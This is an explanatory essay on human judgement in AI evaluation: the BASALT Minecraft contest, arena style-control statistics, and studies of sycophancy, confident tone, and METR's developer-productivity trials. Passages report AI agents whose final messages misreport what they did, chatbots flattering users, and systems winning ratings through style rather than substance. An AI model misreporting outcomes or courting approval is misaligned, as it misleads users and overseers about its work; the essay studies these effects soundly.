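BASALT's rules allowed entrants to do almost anything, including writing their own reward functions or programming the agent's behaviour by hand. The rules mainly prohibited extracting hidden information from the game, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because a designer in the real world couldn't get information that way. Shah saw this freedom as an advantage over older benchmarks, whose organisers had to forbid entrants from writing down the goal.

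When the organisers announced the contest, one critic objected that people could enter it without having their agents learn the task from human feedback. The critic could imagine solving the waterfall task without machine learning, though only with a massive amount of work. Handwritten rules might work for tasks this simple but fail on harder ones. In that case, winning would be little evidence of how well a method learns goals.

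The lead organiser answered that real-world designers know their task in advance and can use whatever works, so the contest should let entrants do the same. Handwritten reward functions were unlikely to perform well unless someone spent a great deal of time on them. Heuristics, or hand-programmed rules for behaviour, were a greater concern. The four tasks were plausibly simple enough for heuristics to work, but the organisers expected that they were not. They had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy to solve by hand.

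The results went partly against that bet. KAIROS won in 2021 with an agent that combined learning with a good deal of engineering. The team trained an image classifier on about 82,000 hand-labelled pictures to recognise features such as caves, mountains and animals. It also trained the agent to navigate by imitating the human recordings. A hand-built controller determined when to switch subtasks, and experts programmed the behaviours that the agent had failed to learn. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the attempt as soon as the classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

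KAIROS also won the prize for the most human-like agent, which raters decided in the same way as the main ranking. Raters evidently could not tell, or did not mind, that much of the behaviour was scripted. They saw only videos, so they could not reward an entrant for having learned something.

An agent that learned entirely from the recordings still finished second that year, only 0.06 behind. Its team, obsidian, used the same method on all four tasks. NotYourRL, in third place, also tried training with a reward model. To save time, it generated the preferences automatically instead of asking people, for instance by always preferring a clip of a human player to a clip of the agent. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80% accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left the reward model out of its final entry. According to the retrospective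 by Shah and colleagues, none of the top teams used live human feedback.

In 2022 the partly scripted approach won by a much wider margin. GoUp observed that all four tasks involve walking around, finding a suitable spot and then doing something there. It used a model OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos for the walking. It trained image recognisers on thousands of hand-labelled pictures to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. It scripted the building as fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors.

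KAIROS entered again with three of its four members from the year before, and this time relied on demonstrations and human preferences. It scored slightly below the simple imitation agent that the organisers supplied as a baseline.

| 2022 entry | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Trained recognition and movement, scripted building | 0.73 |
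| UniTeam | Copied human actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitated the recordings | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Learned from demonstrations and human preferences | −0.36 |
| Random agent | Chose actions at random | −1.35 |

Milani and colleagues present KAIROS as an example of the tension between a contest's intent and its scoring. The team closely followed the aim of BASALT 2022, which was to encourage research on training models with human feedback, but finished low in the rankings. It still received a $1,000 research prize. Five advisers each chose one team for such a prize after reading about its approach and watching its agent, and they tended to prefer elegant and ambitious ideas, even from teams with low scores. KAIROS received one vote. UniTeam received two, as did KABasalt, which had also tried to build a reward model and scored −0.38.

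The raters had to say which agent did the task better, and GoUp's agent probably did, so their choice does not show that they were biased. Someone who wanted a house in the village would have agreed with them. The organisers had a separate aim for the contest, which was to advance a certain kind of research. The raters could judge only the tasks, so the organisers needed other people to judge the research.

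Milani and colleagues describe two ways to make a contest's scores better reflect what its organisers intended. Organisers can restrict the permitted methods, as earlier MineRL contests did, but they then have to check compliance and repeatedly clarify which methods are allowed. Or they can permit any method and offer extra prizes for interesting research. Milani and colleagues also recommend giving future entrants a more varied set of working examples, so that those who want to try the intended approach have a starting point.

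Shah and colleagues defend the open rules by arguing that any way of solving the tasks counts as progress. That is reasonable if the aim is to have agents that can do these four things. But GoUp's routine for walls is useless to someone who wants a bridge, whereas a good method for learning from people should work for both. The more an entry relies on scripts, the more its score depends on the particular tasks, and the harder it is to claim that any other goal would have served as well. In *BEDD*, the dataset from the 2022 contest, Milani and colleagues warn that because they released all the data and code, researchers may tailor their methods to these few tasks and give a false impression of progress.

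A simpler explanation for the scripts' success than rater bias is that the learning methods of 2022 were bad at building houses. On that task GoUp scored 1.11 and no other team scored above 0.04. The results do not show that the scripts won by exploiting a quirk of the raters, as the spectacular tour does in the invented example. They also do not show that handwritten rules can solve the tasks, since GoUp's average was still far below that of either human.

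### What entrants knew about their raters

Entrants who aim at the raters' judgement need a way to find out what it is, so the proposal included a public leaderboard where anyone could compare agents. After their first submission, entrants would also have to judge other people's agents, which Shah and colleagues expected to take an hour or two for a new set of four agents. On the contest's website, AIcrowd suggested that entrants try the rating process because it would determine their scores. A lottery with five $100 prizes encouraged people to submit more comparisons.

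But the people who voted on that leaderboard did not decide the prizes. Paid comparisons cost around $100 per submission, so the organisers used contractors only at the end. In 2021, eight contractors supplied the comparisons for the final ranking. In 2022, the organisers instead used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, recruited after the submission deadline. Entrants had no chance to see how these people voted and adjust their agents accordingly.

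In 2021 the final ranking was completely different from the one on the public leaderboard. Shah and colleagues put this down to too few public votes. The contractors may also have had different preferences from the volunteers and entrants, but to test this, both groups would have had to judge the same pairs of videos. Either way, entrants learned little from the leaderboard about how the contractors would judge. Shah and colleagues advise future organisers to make the public leaderboard accurate or remove it.

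Entrants read the same task descriptions as the raters, and anyone who plays Minecraft has some idea of what other players will like. Entrants didn't need a leaderboard to know that an agent should leave the starting area. The claim that they could anticipate the raters holds up well for gross failures like staying there.

The argument is weaker for the finer preferences that separate good entries. It assumes that a shared bias is part of the goal and that the best method will learn it. If nobody can discover the bias in advance, winning depends more on happening to build the kind of waterfall that these particular raters like. The contest was still fair in the sense that all entrants were equally unaware of the bias. That may be enough to justify awarding a prize, but it does not show that the best method would learn the bias.

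Random variation in the votes was a separate problem. In 2021 KAIROS, obsidian and NotYourRL scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues thought that another round of judging could plausibly have changed their order. TrueSkill estimated a standard deviation of around 0.7 for a typical agent's score on one task. If the errors on the four tasks were independent, an agent's average score would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.35. The difference between two teams' averages would then have a standard deviation of about 0.5, roughly four times the gap between first and third place. First place won $5,000 and third place won $2,000.

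By the same rough calculation, the gap of 0.50 between third and fourth place was about one standard deviation. The top three's lead over the rest was therefore less secure than Shah and colleagues suggest when they describe it as large.

KAIROS also owed its victory to a single task. It scored 2.81 on the waterfall and averaged slightly below zero on the other three tasks. No team made much progress on the house, but each of the top three teams led the other two on one of the remaining tasks. Shah and colleagues took this as a sign that they had chosen a good variety of tasks. The winner therefore also depended on how the organisers combined the task scores. Without the waterfall, obsidian would have come first with 0.74 and NotYourRL second with 0.69.

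In 2021, 80% of comparisons ended in a draw, and these draws provide little evidence about which features raters preferred. All the house scores lay between −0.12 and 0.18. A trade-off between good looks and care for the village should be most visible in the house task, but hardly any agent that year got far enough to face that choice.

The organisers collected better evidence in 2022. Mechanical Turk workers could take part only if they had completed at least 10,000 jobs, had at least 99% of their previous work accepted, and passed a short quiz about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. The organisers then read the written justifications and removed 417 answers (12% of the total) with copied or irrelevant text, which left 3,049 answers from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues found the justifications very helpful for spotting careless work. About ten of the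 workers gave more than a hundred answers each, but none gave more than about a tenth of the total.

Raters were also more willing to choose.

| Task | Valid answers | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 31% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 44% |
| House | 731 | 44% |

The organisers collected extra answers for the pen and house tasks because so many comparisons there were draws. GoUp's lead of 0.60 over the second-placed team looks much safer than KAIROS's lead of 0.06 the year before. The gaps between the lower-placed teams were again tiny. The two winners' scores come from different groups of agents, so GoUp's 0.73 does not mean it was slightly better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67.

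Even carefully selected raters may not have watched everything. The organisers paid $3.75 per answer, expecting each to take 15 minutes, but workers took only a little over five on average. For the house task, they took just over six minutes to compare two videos and fill in the form, although each agent had up to 12 minutes to build its house. Unless the agents stopped early or the videos ran faster than the game, many raters must have skipped parts.

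Skipping ahead matters more for some features than for others. A rater who jumps to the end will usually see whether there is a house, but may miss the moment when the agent dug up somebody's wheat. Workers had a financial reason to hurry, and entrants could not know which parts the workers would skip.

### Separate questions about the same videos

An overall pick does not show why a rater chose one agent. Shah and colleagues admitted this problem in their 2021 proposal and planned to ask raters about specific features as well, but warned that raters might still be influenced by something the organisers had not thought to ask about. By 2022 the form had a detailed list of such questions. The *BEDD* dataset contains 27,905 answers, about nine for each pair of videos. For example, raters said whether each player had made a waterfall, who had chosen the better place for it and who had taken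 the better picture.

On that task, GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players than its other results would suggest. It did markedly worse at choosing a location, taking the picture, moving efficiently and looking human. As Milani and colleagues point out, someone who checked only for a waterfall would have missed these weaknesses. In the cave task, the agent was reasonably good at searching likely areas but still had trouble finding caves, perhaps because it struggled to recognise them.

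These raters noticed quality beyond task completion. This is some evidence in favour of human judgement, because a simple check for flowing water would have given GoUp too much credit. The two human players also scored higher than the learning agents on every factor, as we would expect if the questions measured something sensible.

Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check whether raters' answers make sense. It should do badly on every factor except causing the least harm. An agent that presses keys at random will seldom build a house, but it probably won't destroy much of the village either. An agent that clears a plot and puts up walls has many more chances to break something. A high score for harmlessness may therefore mean that an agent was careful, or only that it never began the task.

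This makes it hard to give harm a fixed weight in the overall verdict. Too much weight would let a random agent beat a competent builder who knocked one block off a fence, while too little would lead raters to forgive the builder for flattening a farm. A designer probably wants harmlessness to count only among agents that have done the job.

Researchers could use the answers to study how raters weighed harm against a good house, for example by checking which agent won when the better-looking house came with more damage. Milani and colleagues suggest using the dataset to find which factors most influence the overall verdict. That would measure the weight raters give to harm they noticed, but it would not uncover harm they missed, because the same people supplied both the verdict and the answer about harm from the same videos. Finding missed harm would require an independent record, such as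 the game's log of broken blocks.

The abstract for the organisers' presentation of the 2022 results, NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights*, mentions surprising decisions by the human evaluators.

An evaluation can avoid such surprises by not using raters' overall preferences. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tests a new Minecraft agent, Mirror, and the BASALT baselines in the worlds from the 2022 contest. For fairness, it replaces the contest's deliberately fuzzy criteria with objective ones. In the cave task, an agent succeeds if it enters a cave or ravine. In the waterfall task, it has to place the water and end the attempt with the waterfall in view.

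Different researchers can apply these criteria and get much the same answer, and entrants don't have to guess what raters will like. But the criteria also drop "beautiful" and "scenic" from the task, so a trickle down a dirt bank passes as easily as a cascade off a cliff. By this standard, GoUp's agent would lose little for its poor choice of location or its unattractive pictures, which were among the reasons raters had marked it down.

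## Features that raters reward and perhaps should not

The BASALT organisers asked for a scenic picture of the waterfall, so their raters were right to care about it. Chatbot users seldom ask for bold text or a cheerful tone, yet answers with these features win more votes. Public arenas have released enough votes to measure how strongly each feature correlates with winning. It is harder to tell whether the feature caused the wins and whether raters should have rewarded it.

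### Length, layout and tone

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, runs a chat service that occasionally shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Layout mattered too. Models that often returned plain text without headings or bold type, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, tended to rank lower.

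An answer's tone also correlates with how often it wins. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort chatbot answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except the mildly negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, probably because some users had typed requests like "Roast me". It would be odd to call those users' votes biased, since they wanted harshness.

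A strong model may write answers that are longer, friendlier and more accurate than a weak model's, and these percentages don't show which of the three led raters to prefer its answers.

### How style control works

Style control is a statistical attempt to separate style from substance. It dates from August 2024, when LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, was puzzled by the site's ranking. The small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes two hypothetical models, one that gives correct but terse answers and one that gives weaker answers that are long and attractively formatted. A single score cannot show that the first is better on substance and the second on style.

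LMSYS measured every answer's length in tokens and counted its headers, lists and bold passages. For each pair of answers, it divided the difference in each of these four measures by the sum of the two values. A difference of 20 tokens therefore comes to about 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020), but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60), where it is far more noticeable. LMSYS then rescaled the results for each measure to have a standard deviation of 1.

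The rescaled differences, z1 to z4, go into the Bradley-Terry formula next to the models' scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + w1 z1 + w2 z2 + w3 z3 + w4 z4)))

The computer finds the scores and four weights that make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate the scores from the weights because the same model's answers vary in length. If A does better against B when A writes longer answers, the weight on length rises. The score sA then measures A's advantage when the two answers have the same style, and the arena publishes this score.

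Length turned out to matter far more than formatting.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

A weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Suppose A beats B in 64% of their comparisons, a lead of 100 points, or 0.576 in the units of the formula. If A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's, length accounts for 0.249 of that lead. Subtracting it leaves 0.327, or 57 points, so A should win about 58% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

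The top model kept its place after the adjustment, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the method could not rule out other explanations. For example, writing out its reasoning may make a model's answer both longer and better.

Style control has been the default view of the leaderboard at Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same adjustment for its own ratings. Arena has also tried adding tone and emoji to the features it adjusts for. But LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that the ranking of models that search the web went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025, because style had different effects there.

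### The French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested a longer list of features using data from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works for the arena, and the other two are at a Paris university. They started with 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner, and ranked the 116 models that had at least 100 votes. In about 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so they counted only the text the user could have seen when voting.

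They first tested each kind of formatting alone, then all five kinds together. Finally, they added length and several measures of language, using the 127,092 votes for which they had every measurement. The table shows the increase in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. All figures control for which models were competing.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
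|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Length | | | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | 16.8% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings and more lists, so the figure for a feature tested alone partly reflects the others. In the last column, lists no longer have a statistically reliable association with winning.

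The 8.3% for length probably understates how well long answers do. The final formula also includes the ratio of different words to all words, which automatically falls as an answer gets longer, and a lower ratio was strongly associated with winning. The two measures overlap so much that the formula cannot cleanly separate their effects.

Vocabulary variety avoids this problem because Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, which has almost no relation to an answer's total length. Its association with winning remained when they left out common function words (11.7%) or capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names (13.3%). Voters may enjoy varied prose, or they may be rewarding information, since an answer about a rash that names three possible conditions also uses more different words than one that keeps saying "skin problem".

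Each of these associations is small. Between two evenly matched models, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. The associations have a larger effect on the ranking because many models have similar scores and each model's style is consistent. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the company's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

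### Does removing style improve the ranking?

On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Most people who follow AI would find the style-controlled ranking more believable. LMSYS had also started from a sense that the order looked wrong. But if we judge an adjustment by whether it promotes the models we already thought were best, we learn only whether its results match our existing opinions.

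Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the ranking with seven benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, that do not use arena votes. The figures below are rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
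|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
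| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. None of these changes is statistically reliable. The seven results are also not independent, because many of the same models appear in each row and a model that is good at science is usually good at mathematics. The results give no sign that style control brought the ranking closer to ability, but they are too weak to show that it made the ranking worse.

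GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose moves looked convincing, are missing from the comparison with the Epoch index, the broadest of the seven. The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, science and code, while people also ask Compar:IA about cooking, health and their careers. An adjusted ranking could therefore be a better guide to which models give sensible health advice without agreeing more closely with a test of advanced mathematics.

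Even so, the result is evidence against the common inference that style predicts votes only because it misleads voters. If that were true, removing the effect of style should have made the ranking follow ability at least slightly more closely. One reason it might not is that better models also format their answers better. Models' average use of formatting had a correlation of 0.60 with their raw ratings, which fits this explanation. It fits equally well with formatting misleading voters, because the ratings come from the same votes that formatting may have swayed.

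### When length is completeness

Suppose a parent asks two chatbots about a child's fever. One adds 200 words listing the danger signs that call for a doctor, and the other adds 200 words about how worrying a fever can be. Style control makes the same deduction from both, based on the average effect of extra length across all votes. The first chatbot therefore loses some of the credit it earned for useful information, while the second may lose more than it gained from padding.

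The French data contain hints that voters often reward substance. Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer ones. We would expect this pattern if short answers often leave out something useful and long answers seldom do. Code blocks were associated with winning when people asked for code (13.1%) and with losing when they asked for a piece of writing (−6.1%), so whether voters like code blocks seems to depend on the request. The code block finding is tentative because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword and never checked how accurate the sorting was.

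Results on waiting time suggest that a feature can earn a positive weight even if raters don't like it for its own sake. Scale AI included loading time in its formula and found that slower answers won more often. It suggested that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but also that the formula might be missing some other cause. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a site where people upload data and compare two complete analyses. Analyses that took one standard deviation longer had 59% higher odds of winning. Yet these users did not enjoy waiting. When they stopped an unfinished analysis after the other was ready, they did so within ten minutes 81% of the time. Most likely, longer runs did more work, which the other features in the formula captured only partly. Answer length could earn a positive weight in the same way.

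On the same site, reports with more words won 68% of the time. Once Sun and colleagues controlled for the competing models and eight other features, word count was no longer clearly associated with winning. Figures were associated with 68% higher odds of winning, and tables with 58% higher odds. A chart may help someone understand their data, so this doesn't prove bias either.

Sun and colleagues also looked for pairs of reports in which one had the better figures and the other was more correct. Three AI judges examined 500 pairs and agreed on 37 such cases. Human users chose the more correct report in 15 of them (40.5%). This is worrying, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be slightly above half. The result also depends on the AI judges' assessments of correctness.

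### Holding accuracy constant

A more direct approach is to measure each answer's accuracy and include it in the formula. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did this for 115,396 Arena comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. Their formula also included thirteen style features, each model's identity and the type of request.

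Accuracy mattered most. Between two answers in the same style from the same model, a typical user would choose one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time. But they would choose a perfectly accurate answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation longer than the other 60% of the time. By these estimates, a perfectly accurate answer and one that scored 6 but was one standard deviation longer would be about equally likely to be chosen.

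That suggests voters give length too much weight, but two things could exaggerate the effect. First, the accuracy scores contain errors. When Fradkin and colleagues grouped the scores into low, middle and high, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 81% of answers. Such errors make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is, and can make length seem more important. Second, the formula doesn't measure completeness, and a short answer can be accurate but leave out half of what the user needed. Voters who seem to reward length may therefore be rewarding completeness.

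An answer with a positive tone had only about a 51% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical one. Arena's figure of 64% compared very positive answers with neutral ones and did not control for length or accuracy, so the two numbers measure somewhat different things. Still, much of raters' apparent preference for cheerful answers may be due to other qualities of those answers.

Users also seem to differ in which features they like. An answer with a table wins 54% of the time against the same answer without one, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the version without. About 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues inferred these shares from the spread of votes and did not follow individuals, so some of the variation may come from the same person wanting a table one day and not the next.

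If these estimates are roughly right, "bias" is a poor word for part of what style control removes. A table may help one reader and annoy another, and each votes accordingly. Style control subtracts the average preference, which many voters do not share.

### Rewriting the answer

Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment in which an arena would add or remove formatting at random. Changing the style while leaving the content alone would separate these explanations better than any formula. It could also test their prediction that bold text may matter most when users know little else about a model. When users voted after a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% after two or more exchanges. But the users who carry on talking may be different people, or have different questions, and random formatting would show which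 explanation is right.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version back into a plainer one. Raters compared the two rewrites, so both answers carried whatever traces the rewriting had left. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

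On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12. In the arenas, however, longer answers clearly win. This difference suggests that arena voters respond at least partly to what long answers contain.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. In a sample pair about exercise, the short version lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits. The long version covers much the same points in stodgy prose, but adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that stress involves cortisol. A rater could therefore reject the long version for its writing alone, even though it has more information.

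Lists were an exception to the general dislike. The AI systems that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the list version about 90% of the time, and their reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of the pairs, so people must also have preferred lists in most cases. Since both versions made roughly the same points, this is better evidence than the arenas can give that people like lists in themselves. Experiments on preferences alone cannot settle whether they should.

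### Agreement with the user

Human raters in the same experiment chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, but there is no sign that the raters strongly preferred flattery.

This finding is less reassuring than it sounds because the raters were watching a chatbot flatter somebody else. Bharadwaj and colleagues had generated the opinions themselves, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and many of the raters may not have held them. In an arena, the person who gives the opinion also casts the vote, and people are probably more forgiving of flattery when they are its target. To test this, researchers would have to ask raters for their own views and then show them answers that agree or disagree.

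We cannot yet tell from arena votes whether voters reward answers that agree with their opinions, because the formulas used by LMSYS, Scale AI, Compar:IA and Fradkin and colleagues all leave agreement out. Positive tone is a poor substitute measure, since an answer may agree in a flat tone or disagree cheerfully. If voters do reward agreement, current style control will not remove its effect from the models' scores.

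### Confidence and perceived errors

The clearest evidence that raters make a real mistake concerns confident tone, because researchers compared the raters' judgements with a check of the facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to write either authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if it did not. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex each answer was. The study collected 7,200 sets of ratings on 1,500 answers.

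Changing the tone might also change how many errors an answer really contains. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with this check, the paid raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive.

Raters made the opposite mistake with the cautious answers. They reported more factual errors than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. Raters seem to have penalised them for sounding unsure. The instruction to be cautious also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, but Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of these comparisons.

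The researchers had designed the experiment and expected tone to matter, so they were not neutral judges. Their check still makes this study more informative than a correlation between style and votes. A preference for long answers or lists may be reasonable, but a rater who marks a false statement as true because it sounds confident has clearly made a mistake.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity had one of 0.53. These correlations are harder to interpret because a good answer may strike people as more assertive. Another part of the study shows that raters' judgement of one quality can affect their judgement of another. When raters saw answers next to the wrong request, they marked them as less factually accurate, apparently because the answers were plainly useless, although the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request.

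In more recent votes on Arena, people showed little general preference for answers that sound sure. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, with accuracy and length held constant, an answer with tentative wording has a 47.5% chance of beating an otherwise identical rival, and one with assertive wording has just under a 49% chance. The earlier finding may still hold, because Hosking and colleagues asked people to find errors, whereas Arena's voters only had to say which answer they preferred, and many may never have checked the facts.

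Instructions may also affect which tone raters favour. OpenAI asked its contractors to reward humility, and InstructGPT's hedging suggested that this had influenced their ratings. When Hosking and colleagues let raters judge quality by whatever criteria they thought important, cautious answers got the lowest scores. Designers can tell raters which tone to prefer, but raters still have to check a confident answer to know whether its confidence is justified.

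## Features that matter and that raters miss

A rater who doubts a confident answer can at least check the facts. Other failures raise no doubts, because the answer reads well and the problem is somewhere raters cannot see or do not think to check.

### Why raters miss things

Sometimes a problem is visible in the response, but the rater lacks the knowledge or time to notice it. Suppose a chatbot writes a sign-up page for a shop's website, and the code stores customers' passwords as plain text. The page works, so a rater who knows nothing about security won't object. An expert with two minutes for each comparison may also miss the problem.

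Expertise doesn't help raters who can't see the evidence. An agent that operates a computer for someone usually ends with a message about what it did, and the user may see little else. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests such agents on tasks for users with different needs and tastes. In two groups of cases where the agents fell short, 45% and 26% of their final messages did not match what had happened. Among 205 of these failures, satisfaction was higher when the message misreported the outcome.

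Raters can miss effects that appear after they give their rating. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment comparing chatbots built to seek a relationship with the user and chatbots built to avoid one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than the others did. This advantage shrank over the month, and people's longer-term wellbeing did not improve. A rating at the end of an early chat would have recorded only the better mood.

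A chatbot's responses can also affect people who don't rate them. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to leave his sister off the guest list, he may give the response a thumbs up, but that rating won't reflect his sister's view.

These causes need different remedies. A security expert with enough time would find the passwords but would not know how the sister feels. Waiting a month would show that a mood had faded, but it would not correct an agent's false report unless someone checked what the agent had done.

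Raters almost never have evidence of how things would have gone without the AI. Users need that evidence to judge whether a tool helped them, but they can seldom get it.

### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, supplied that evidence for 16 software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude models from early 2025.

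| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they took 80 minutes with AI, but they actually took about 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers believed they had made.

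The developers reported their own time on each task, so they were not mistaken about how long each one took. They could also tell long tasks from short ones in advance, as their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But they did each task only once, either with AI allowed or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition.

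The work may have felt faster than it was because people judge time partly by effort, and working with AI may have been less tiring. Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle for slightly longer.

The result applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, much of it following unwritten conventions that an AI could not know. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks for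 fear of having to do them without AI.

This problem became much worse when METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. The follow-up, published in February (METR, 2026), covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to join the experiment. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

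METR concluded that the experiment probably underestimated the benefit and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The follow-up does not show whether developers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. Both answers can be right, because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. The time saved, even if measured accurately, would then overstate the benefit.

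METR suspects that the answers about value are too high as well. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It is not possible to tell from the survey how common such overstatement is, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

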